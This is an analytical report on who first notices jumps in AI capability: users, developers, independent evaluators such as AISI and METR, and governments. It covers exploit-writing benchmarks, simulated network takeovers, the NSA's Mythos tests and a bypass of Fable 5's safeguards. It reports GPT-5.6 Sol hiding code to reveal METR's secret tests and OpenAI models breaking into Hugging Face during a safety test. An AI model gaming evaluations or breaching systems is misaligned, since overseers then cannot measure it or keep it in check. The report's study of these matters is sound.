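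The first CyberGym results show how easily a tester can underestimate a model. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a sample of tasks when Wang and colleagues gave it minimal time to reason and 22.0% when they gave it much more, the best result in the study. OpenAI's o4-mini scored poorly, in part because it often stopped to ask for confirmation.

Which tasks a model solves also depends on how it is used. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with four agent programs, which achieved similar scores but tended to solve different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best program alone. This supports the argument from breadth of use, although some of the gain must come from having four attempts instead of one.

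The study also found 34 zero-day vulnerabilities. Agents found some of them by accident, when an attempt to reproduce an old flaw also crashed the latest version of the program. The rest came from a deliberate search of 431 projects, in which GPT-5 found 22 new flaws and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common. This was a substantial result but not the first of its kind, since Google's Big Sleep had already found a zero-day vulnerability in SQLite.

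CyberGym covers only memory flaws and stops once the program crashes, so it gave little indication of Mythos Preview's skill at complete attacks. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw on its own, trigger it and repair it.

#### Exploit writing before Mythos Preview

Well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an outsider published clear evidence that AI models could write exploits. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) reports giving two commercially available models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. He set six challenges that varied the defences and the attacker's goal. The models wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six challenges and Opus 4.5 solved four.

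Success was easy to check. In some challenges, QuickJS had no way to open a network connection, so if a connection arrived, the exploit had worked. Most successful runs took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest challenge, GPT-5.2 had to write a file to disk despite several layers of protection. It took just over three hours and chained seven function calls in a way that Heelan had never seen described.

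He acknowledges that QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences. But he published his code and data so others could repeat the work, and heise online's *AI and Security* compares this openness favourably with reports that readers have to take on trust.

Heelan's post appeared on 18 January 2026, 37 days before Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview and 79 days before the public announcement. It showed that models could already write exploits for a small target. Anthropic's later Firefox results showed that a full browser engine was much harder. Opus 4.6 almost always failed there, even though it was newer than the model Heelan used. Heelan, an outside researcher, had noticed an early stage of the trend, but it was Anthropic that noticed the jump on harder targets.

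According to the same post, Heelan could not have gone further alone because he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models. As the challenges got harder, he had kept finding solutions by spending more. He wrote that nobody had a clear idea of what current models could do, because most tests used old flaws or artificial puzzles. He asked developers to spend billions of tokens attacking targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish the results even if they found nothing. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview contained much of what he had asked for.

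### Abilities that ordinary users found

The best-known discovery by users is that GPT-3 reasons better when it writes out its steps. OpenAI gave the first outside users access to the model in June 2020. By July, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found that the model did better at arithmetic when they had a character explain each step. Bowman puts the discovery several months after GPT-3's public release, but he relies mainly on academic papers, which appeared after the players' posts.

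Academics took almost two years to measure the simplest form of the trick. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions for a later version of GPT-3. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. The model had not changed, so this was a capability overhang in the strict sense.

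The players' discovery also shows a weakness of relying on users. They noticed early, but they measured nothing and posted on forums that few researchers read. In 2021, someone looking up how well GPT-3 could reason would have found low scores in the scientific literature and, with luck, posts by a few gamers who said it could reason better than that.

Users discovered another ability in September 2023, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The company presented it as a replacement for some older models that continue text instead of chatting. Within about a day, the software engineer Grant Slatton announced that it could play chess at a rating of around 1800, the level of a good club player. He gave it the moves so far in the notation that chess databases use and let it continue from there. OpenAI's chat models, including the more capable GPT-4, played much worse and often made illegal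 moves.

Other people soon tested the claim. Mathieu Acher, a computer science professor in France, ran the model against the chess program Stockfish and estimated the model's rating at about 1750, though it made an illegal move in roughly one game in six. Discovery by users works best when anyone can run the model, because other people can then check a surprising claim within days.

The third case involves o3, the model that Heelan used. OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025 with the ability to crop and enlarge parts of an image as it reasoned. By the next day, users were asking it where photographs of streets, restaurants and menus were taken, and the technology site TechCrunch was reporting how often it got the answer right. The privacy risk was obvious, because a stranger could use o3 to find out where someone's holiday pictures were taken.

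It is less clear that o3's skill at this was a jump. TechCrunch tried the same photographs on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which often reached the same answer faster. Many users may have been noticing an ability that had been available for months, because a new release prompted them to try it.

| Ability | Model | Who found it | Days from release to public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning when it writes out each step | GPT-3 | Players of AI Dungeon and other early users | About 20 to 50 |
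| Chess at club level | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Grant Slatton, a user | About 1 |
| Exploiting known flaws as an agent | GPT-4 (probably the November 2023 version) | Fang and colleagues | About 155 |
| Locating photographs | o3 | Many users | About 1 |
| Finding a new flaw in the Linux kernel | o3 | Heelan | 36 |
| Writing exploits for a small JavaScript engine | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Heelan | 55 and 38 |

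These figures measure the time until the first public report, so the finders noticed somewhat earlier. Others may have noticed even earlier and kept quiet, as criminal and state hackers have good reason to do.

In these six cases, people were quickest to discover the abilities that anyone could see from a single prompt. Users discovered the chess and photograph abilities in about a day. Abilities that required a purpose-built agent, or an expert to sort true reports from false ones, took one to five months to discover. The sample is small and includes only discoveries that became famous, so it cannot show how many abilities users overlooked.

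### Whether the developer already knew

Because developers don't publish everything they measure, an outsider may be the first to report an ability without being the first to notice it.

This objection defeats the photograph case. OpenAI's September 2023 system card for the version of GPT-4 that could read images describes tests of whether the model could name the city in a picture. The company had therefore tested this ability well over a year before o3 came out. Users may have been the first to see how easily o3 could threaten people's privacy, but they did not discover that OpenAI's models could locate photographs.

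The chess case is doubtful too. In a December 2023 research paper, OpenAI staff wrote that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. Somebody at the company had deliberately chosen strong games, and it would be odd to do that and never check how well the model played. However, the paper was about GPT-4 and may not apply to the model Slatton tried. OpenAI also gave no sign, when it released that model, of knowing that the model played chess better than GPT-4 did in conversation.

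Heelan's two discoveries are harder to judge. He was the first to recognise that particular flaw in the Linux kernel, but Google had already shown that AI could find exploitable flaws, and OpenAI could easily have run similar tests on o3 in private. By January 2026 OpenAI had a project called Aardvark, which used its models to look for flaws. Heelan says its results followed the same pattern as his own, with more spending producing more and better findings. He urged OpenAI to add exploit writing to the project, so he evidently had no evidence that it had done so, but he thought it entirely possible that both companies were already working towards this. Anthropic had been testing its models' ability to write exploits for months by April, and it may have started before his post.

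Despite the objection, the GPT-4 agent still partly supports the case that outsiders notice first. OpenAI's published tests had suggested a lower capability, and Fang and colleagues told the company about their results before publishing them. OpenAI's request that they keep the prompt private does not show whether the company had already seen similar attacks, since the request would have made sense either way. OpenAI may well have run its own agents on the newer model without reporting it. But its system card left the public with too low an estimate of the model's capability, which outsiders corrected.

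Step-by-step reasoning is the strongest example of users noticing a capability first. Bowman describes it as a behaviour "that the developers had not been aware of" until users found a way to bring it out. He was in a position to know, because several of the people who built GPT-3 had moved to Anthropic, where he worked. OpenAI's original paper on GPT-3 reports nearly perfect scores on two-digit sums and about one correct answer in ten on five-digit sums, but in those tests the model had to answer immediately. OpenAI was trying to show what its new model could do, so it had every reason to use a technique that made the model much better at mathematics, had it known of one. In October 2021, OpenAI published its own evidence that models solve more problems when they write out their working. Players of a text adventure game had by then known this for about 15 months.

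## The case that independent evaluators notice first

Evaluators measure what they find, unlike the players of AI Dungeon. The two most relevant here are the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Both give the same tasks to models from competing companies, so they can check whether a new model's score breaks from the industry's trend.

*That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, overstates the continuity of AISI's testing a little when it credits the institute with this advantage over Mythos Preview on the grounds that it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023. By its own account, AISI kept building harder tests as models improved, moving from questions in a chat window to "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and then to simulated attacks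 with many steps. Its published scores on the two hardest levels of challenge start with models from August 2025. The scores that go back further, to models from November 2022, are on easier challenges that the best models have outgrown.

People also have more reason to believe an evaluator than a company with a product to sell. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names conflicts of interest as a key problem when AI companies assess their own models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that companies give it access to models and free tokens. This support is a weaker tie than a fee, but METR can't do its evaluations without it.

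### How pre-release testing works

An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that access is voluntary and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side".

Evaluators need the right version of a model as much as they need permission to test it. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score zero on an exploit-writing test that it could easily pass. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, AISI therefore asks for a second version without this training, along with the ability to switch off other safeguards and to fine-tune the model. It also asks for the developer's own test results and advice on how to elicit the model's capabilities. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final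 model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent.

AISI's early approach had three tiers. Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying gain, testers spend another week or two on better elicitation and some work by human experts. A large jump triggers several weeks of deeper testing, which can include trials of how much the model helps people. To save time, AISI writes and reviews its tests and outlines its report before the model arrives.

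A METR time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs should need only a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious successes by hand. Developers don't always allow enough time for this. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they reach the limit before finishing a thorough test.

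Confidentiality agreements then limit what the evaluator may publish, so it may notice a jump and be unable to report it. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential details and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

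### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best evidence of a jump comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

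Those two figures imply that in its seven unsuccessful attempts Mythos Preview averaged only about 18 steps, barely further than Opus 4.6. The model seems to have either got stuck at about the same point as its predecessor or gone a long way past it. Observers would have called this a decent improvement or a breakthrough depending on whether they saw only the averages or only the completions.

A month later AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, so a second company had reached the level of AISI's first Mythos Preview result. Public announcements could not have established this, because companies rarely run each other's unreleased models through the same private test.

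Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of 3 against 6 or larger, in the same direction, nearly one time in five. The newer version's results on a second network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of a real gain. No model had completed that network, which includes industrial control systems, before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

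Neither simulation has active defenders, and a model receives no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

### Telling a jump from a trend

To measure the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

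2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at 8 months, which means almost tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold each year. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out.

Other groups got similar answers. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models on offensive cyber tasks and timed ten security professionals. Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, so it too saw progress speed up.

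AISI had therefore noticed a faster trend before it reported on Mythos Preview. But the February estimate stayed internal until May, so until then outsiders could judge the new model only against a trend that AISI already thought was out of date.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a steeper trend. This somewhat weakens the case that evaluators notice first. AISI had the right tests and years of results, and could tell that something unusual had happened, but it needed results from later models to tell whether the trend had changed.

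AISI was also running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in this set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with older models'. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

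METR popularised this way of measuring progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

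Here *t* is the time a human needs, and *k* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. It also averages over very uneven abilities. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

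To estimate *H*, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100. In January, METR (2026) tried to prevent this problem by enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But on 8 May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

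GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its capability even harder to estimate. In one task, it hid code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
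|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest of the three figures would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The highest would make it an enormous jump. METR endorsed none of them and judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This was reasonable, but it shows how little an evaluator can add once its own test stops working. METR had to use the developer's numbers, and an argument from the trend will always make a jump look unlikely.

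METR published a replacement on 20 November, 196 days after the notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. By then, Astra's first customers had had access to it for 78 days.

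The update also includes work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour tidy problems, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A jump on its chart is therefore good evidence about well-defined technical tasks but much weaker evidence about everything else.

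### Where evaluators don't look

Evaluators find jumps only where they have built a test. AISI's early account lists its priorities as chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards. These are sensible choices for a government body worried about serious harm, but they gave AISI no reason to test whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess. Even within cybersecurity, AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the others.

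Evaluators also have to choose which models to test. AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available, using training compute as a guide, and acknowledged that this could miss others. It has since run its cyber tests on open-weight models too. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. After the update of 8 May 2026, METR listed Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that had no figure.

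Harder tests can be very expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, for a tougher version of a well-known cyber benchmark, one that would use serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that his team would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, thirty flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and each would lose its value as a test once somebody published or repaired it.

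### Testing during training

Some evaluators want to start testing models before training ends. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued for this after OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a safety test. He wrote that release to customers is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a dangerous model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. An evaluator that starts just before release is too late to warn of that damage.

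AISI had suggested something similar in its early account, which proposed testing a model when it beats the previous best on general benchmarks, even if training is unfinished, and again after major updates or when outsiders find better ways to draw out its abilities. AISI was also considering doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the developer will release. How similar the two have to be was an open question, and the later Mythos Preview result suggests that the similarity matters a great deal.

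Frequent testing would have to rely mostly on light, automated tests, with slower, more thorough ones run only when something looks unusual. AISI concedes that the light tests might miss an ability, in which case nobody would run the thorough ones. CyberGym, for example, would have shown little of the jump in Mythos Preview.

An evaluator would notice a jump sooner by testing models during training, but the developer would still be testing the same versions. The evaluator could notice first only with a test that the developer lacked or had not yet run. A test like AISI's private networks might make that possible.

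Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. The article adds that the access is at Anthropic's discretion and falls well short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

### Has an evaluator caught what a developer missed?

The nearest documented case is METR's investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concerns a change in the trend across many models rather than a jump by one. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and said in its August 2026 public risk report that it had not reached it. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

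METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It was much less certain of its view that help from AI accounted for around 80% of it. In informal polls, staff had said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

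METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then challenged the August statement. The review found it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic had already noticed this, however, and METR used the company's own information to correct what the public had heard. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with METR's account of the private one. In the private version, Anthropic put the speed-up at just under two times and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR got 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly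 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR was still well ahead of everyone else outside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that with public models alone, one could defend the view that progress was steady apart from a single step at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models make this hard to believe. METR noticed the acceleration because Anthropic gave it access, and Zvi says METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

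Others changed their minds when METR reported it. Tom Davidson, who writes about how AI might accelerate its own development, describes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) how he came to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Company insiders had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, so the source seems to have mattered. But readers had to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would have shown competitors how to go faster.

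The other possible examples are weaker. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, but R&D World notes that OpenAI's own system card also reported cheating. AISI was the first to see a model complete its own "Cooling Tower" test, but Anthropic may already have known from other tests that this model, the newer version of Mythos Preview, was stronger. There are few documented cases of an evaluator catching something the developer had missed, and none clearly shows an evaluator noticing a jump first.

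Evaluators may notice first more often than the public record shows. If an evaluator finds something before release, the developer can investigate it and describe it in its own announcement, and a confidentiality agreement may stop the evaluator from saying who saw it first. Evaluators ask for the developer's results before they begin, which helps them test well but means they usually start from what the developer has already noticed.

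## What governments and intelligence agencies notice, and when

Britain's AISI tests models itself, but most governments hear of a capability jump only when a company decides to tell them, which suggests that governments learn last. But intelligence agencies have networks, specialists and secrets that no company has, so they may learn things about a model that its developer can't. The events of 2026 partly support both views, because even the best-equipped agency needed somebody to give it the model.

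### Why governments may learn last

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft, and financial regulators have privileged access to new financial products, but AI regulators had little comparable access. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not even cover foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

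Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report evidence of dangerous abilities to governments, outside experts and other developers that also report. Details of training runs would go only to governments. A government would need staff who can interpret a report, the means to keep it secret and the legal power to act on it. Without such staff, a government could receive evidence of a jump and not recognize it.

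Anthropic told the US government about Mythos Preview voluntarily. It briefed senior officials before the 7 April announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, including staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Digital Watch doesn't date the briefings, so we can say only that officials heard about the model within 42 days of Anthropic's staff getting it.

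On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of major banks about the model. British financial regulators began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, and British banks expected a briefing within two weeks. JPMorgan Chase, one of Anthropic's launch partners, could use the model, which gave it better access than some of the officials responsible for protecting the financial system.

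Agencies can also hear about a model without being able to test it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA still had no access two weeks after the announcement. The Treasury was negotiating for access. By then CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce. Companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure have often relied on CISA to tell them which threats matter most.

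### What agencies can learn that companies can't

Sometimes only a government can interpret a test result. If a model proposes a design for part of a nuclear weapon, the developer's staff can't tell whether it would work, because the correct answer is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge since 2024.

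An intelligence agency that already holds secret software flaws has a similar advantage, since a private evaluator would have to buy them at great expense. The agency can check whether a model finds these flaws, without the risk that the model saw the answers in training. It can also run the model against its own classified networks, which no developer can enter without permission.

Spying is the only method that doesn't depend on the developer's consent. An agency might learn what a foreign company's model can do from stolen test results, for example, or by watching how that country's hackers use it. Because this work is secret, there is little public evidence of how often it succeeds.

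### The NSA and Mythos

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, is the best-known example of an agency testing a model on secret targets. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had been trying since February to stop using Anthropic as a supplier. Axios also reported that Britain's intelligence services had access to the model through AISI.

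On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. After The Economist repeated the quotation, social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed being hacked.

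The Economist's reporter, Shashank Joshi, then warned against taking the words literally. He says in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats.

On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing. The model found some flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

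A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum, quotes a later update from Joshi that fits this account. In the update, a US official says that Rudd did say "hours, not weeks" but was talking about a test of the government's own networks, and that Warner misunderstood him. A forum comment is a weak source, so the official's statement to the Associated Press is better evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
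|---|---|
| The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April | Two unnamed sources who spoke to Axios |
| Intelligence agencies tested Mythos on classified systems | An unnamed official, and Warner's account of what Rudd told him |
| Mythos found some flaws within hours | The same unnamed official |
| Mythos broke into almost all classified systems | Only Warner's account of what Rudd told him |

Warner is the only named person to have spoken about the claim on the record. *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026) points out that no agency has published a technical report and nobody has said which systems the claim covers. The blog adds that Rudd came to the NSA in March from special operations, not from intelligence or computing. The claim therefore reached the public through a general and a senator, neither of whom is a hacking specialist.

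The official's account supports the view that agencies can learn things a developer can't. Anthropic could not have tested those networks without the government's help, though as a partner in the exercise it may have heard the results. But the agencies may have learned more about their networks than about the model. Classified networks rely heavily on isolation from the internet, so the software inside may be old and full of known flaws, many of which an earlier model might also have found.

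The agencies could show a jump only if they had run an earlier model on the same systems, and no official has said whether they did. "Hours, not weeks" presumably compares Mythos with human testers. Anthropic announced the jump on 7 April, before the first reports that the NSA was using the model. The case therefore shows that an agency can extend a developer's finding, but not that the NSA noticed the jump first.

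Warner seems to have thought that the government depended on the developer's goodwill. He was arguing for mandatory testing before release, and in a longer version of his remarks on the blog Virtual Uncle, he says "thank God it was Anthropic".

### Fable 5 and the export directive

Two days before Warner spoke, Anthropic had released the model that led to its most serious dispute over safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of those partners, examined Fable 5 and reported a way past its safeguards.

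The sequence below comes mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's public statements. Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic tells the government several times that it plans to release Fable 5, and the government does not object, according to a source close to the company |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
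| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' report |
| 11 to 12 June | At least five other companies call officials too |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export directive barring all foreign nationals from both models |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
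| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The National Law Review describes it as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

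According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before release. The administration still learned of this problem from Amazon, two days after the public got the model. It isn't clear whether Amazon told Anthropic before calling officials.

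#### What the two sides thought the report showed

People familiar with the government's view told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said other models posed no such threat because none was more capable than Mythos. The official thought any model at that level should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. Another source said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the report as an isolated problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

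Anthropic believed the report revealed no special ability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the same problems to weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right way to tell whether the researchers had reached the abilities that made Mythos unusual, because if Haiku could do the same work, they hadn't. Anthropic had an interest in this result and did not publish the problems it used, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison from its post. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. The government has published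 no evidence to the contrary.

More than 100 security experts and executives went further in a letter asking the government to withdraw the directive. They wrote that Mythos models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but not uniquely so. That claim was more accurate in June than it would have been in April. By June, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on one of AISI's simulated networks, although Mythos Preview had clearly led on the exploit benchmarks published in May.

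The government could still have reasonably worried that if researchers found a way past the safeguards within two days, others might soon find a more serious one. Anthropic itself doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant. The two sides disagreed about both what Amazon had found and how much risk to accept. Anthropic's comparison weakens the claim that the report exposed a new danger, but it doesn't show how cautious a government should be.

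Amazon's report may not have been the only cause. The CyberSec Guru cites press reports that officials were alarmed because SK Telecom, a South Korean company with suspected ties to China, had gained access to Mythos 5. That would help explain why the government used export controls, which restrict foreign access, to deal with a weakness that anyone could have exploited. Both explanations could be true, and the letter to Anthropic did not specify the concern.

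Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer reason for lifting the controls, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune).

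The directive also reduced what governments could find out for themselves. The NSA's testers lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, according to an official cited in Defense One (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had lost access. Straight Arrow reports that AISI, as a foreign body, lost access too. However, some early Glasswing testers kept the older Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The CyberSec Guru.

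### Testing agreements

Testing agreements let officials examine models themselves instead of relying on company briefings. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 2 June 2026, a week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an order to set up a wider system, also voluntary, in which the government could vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

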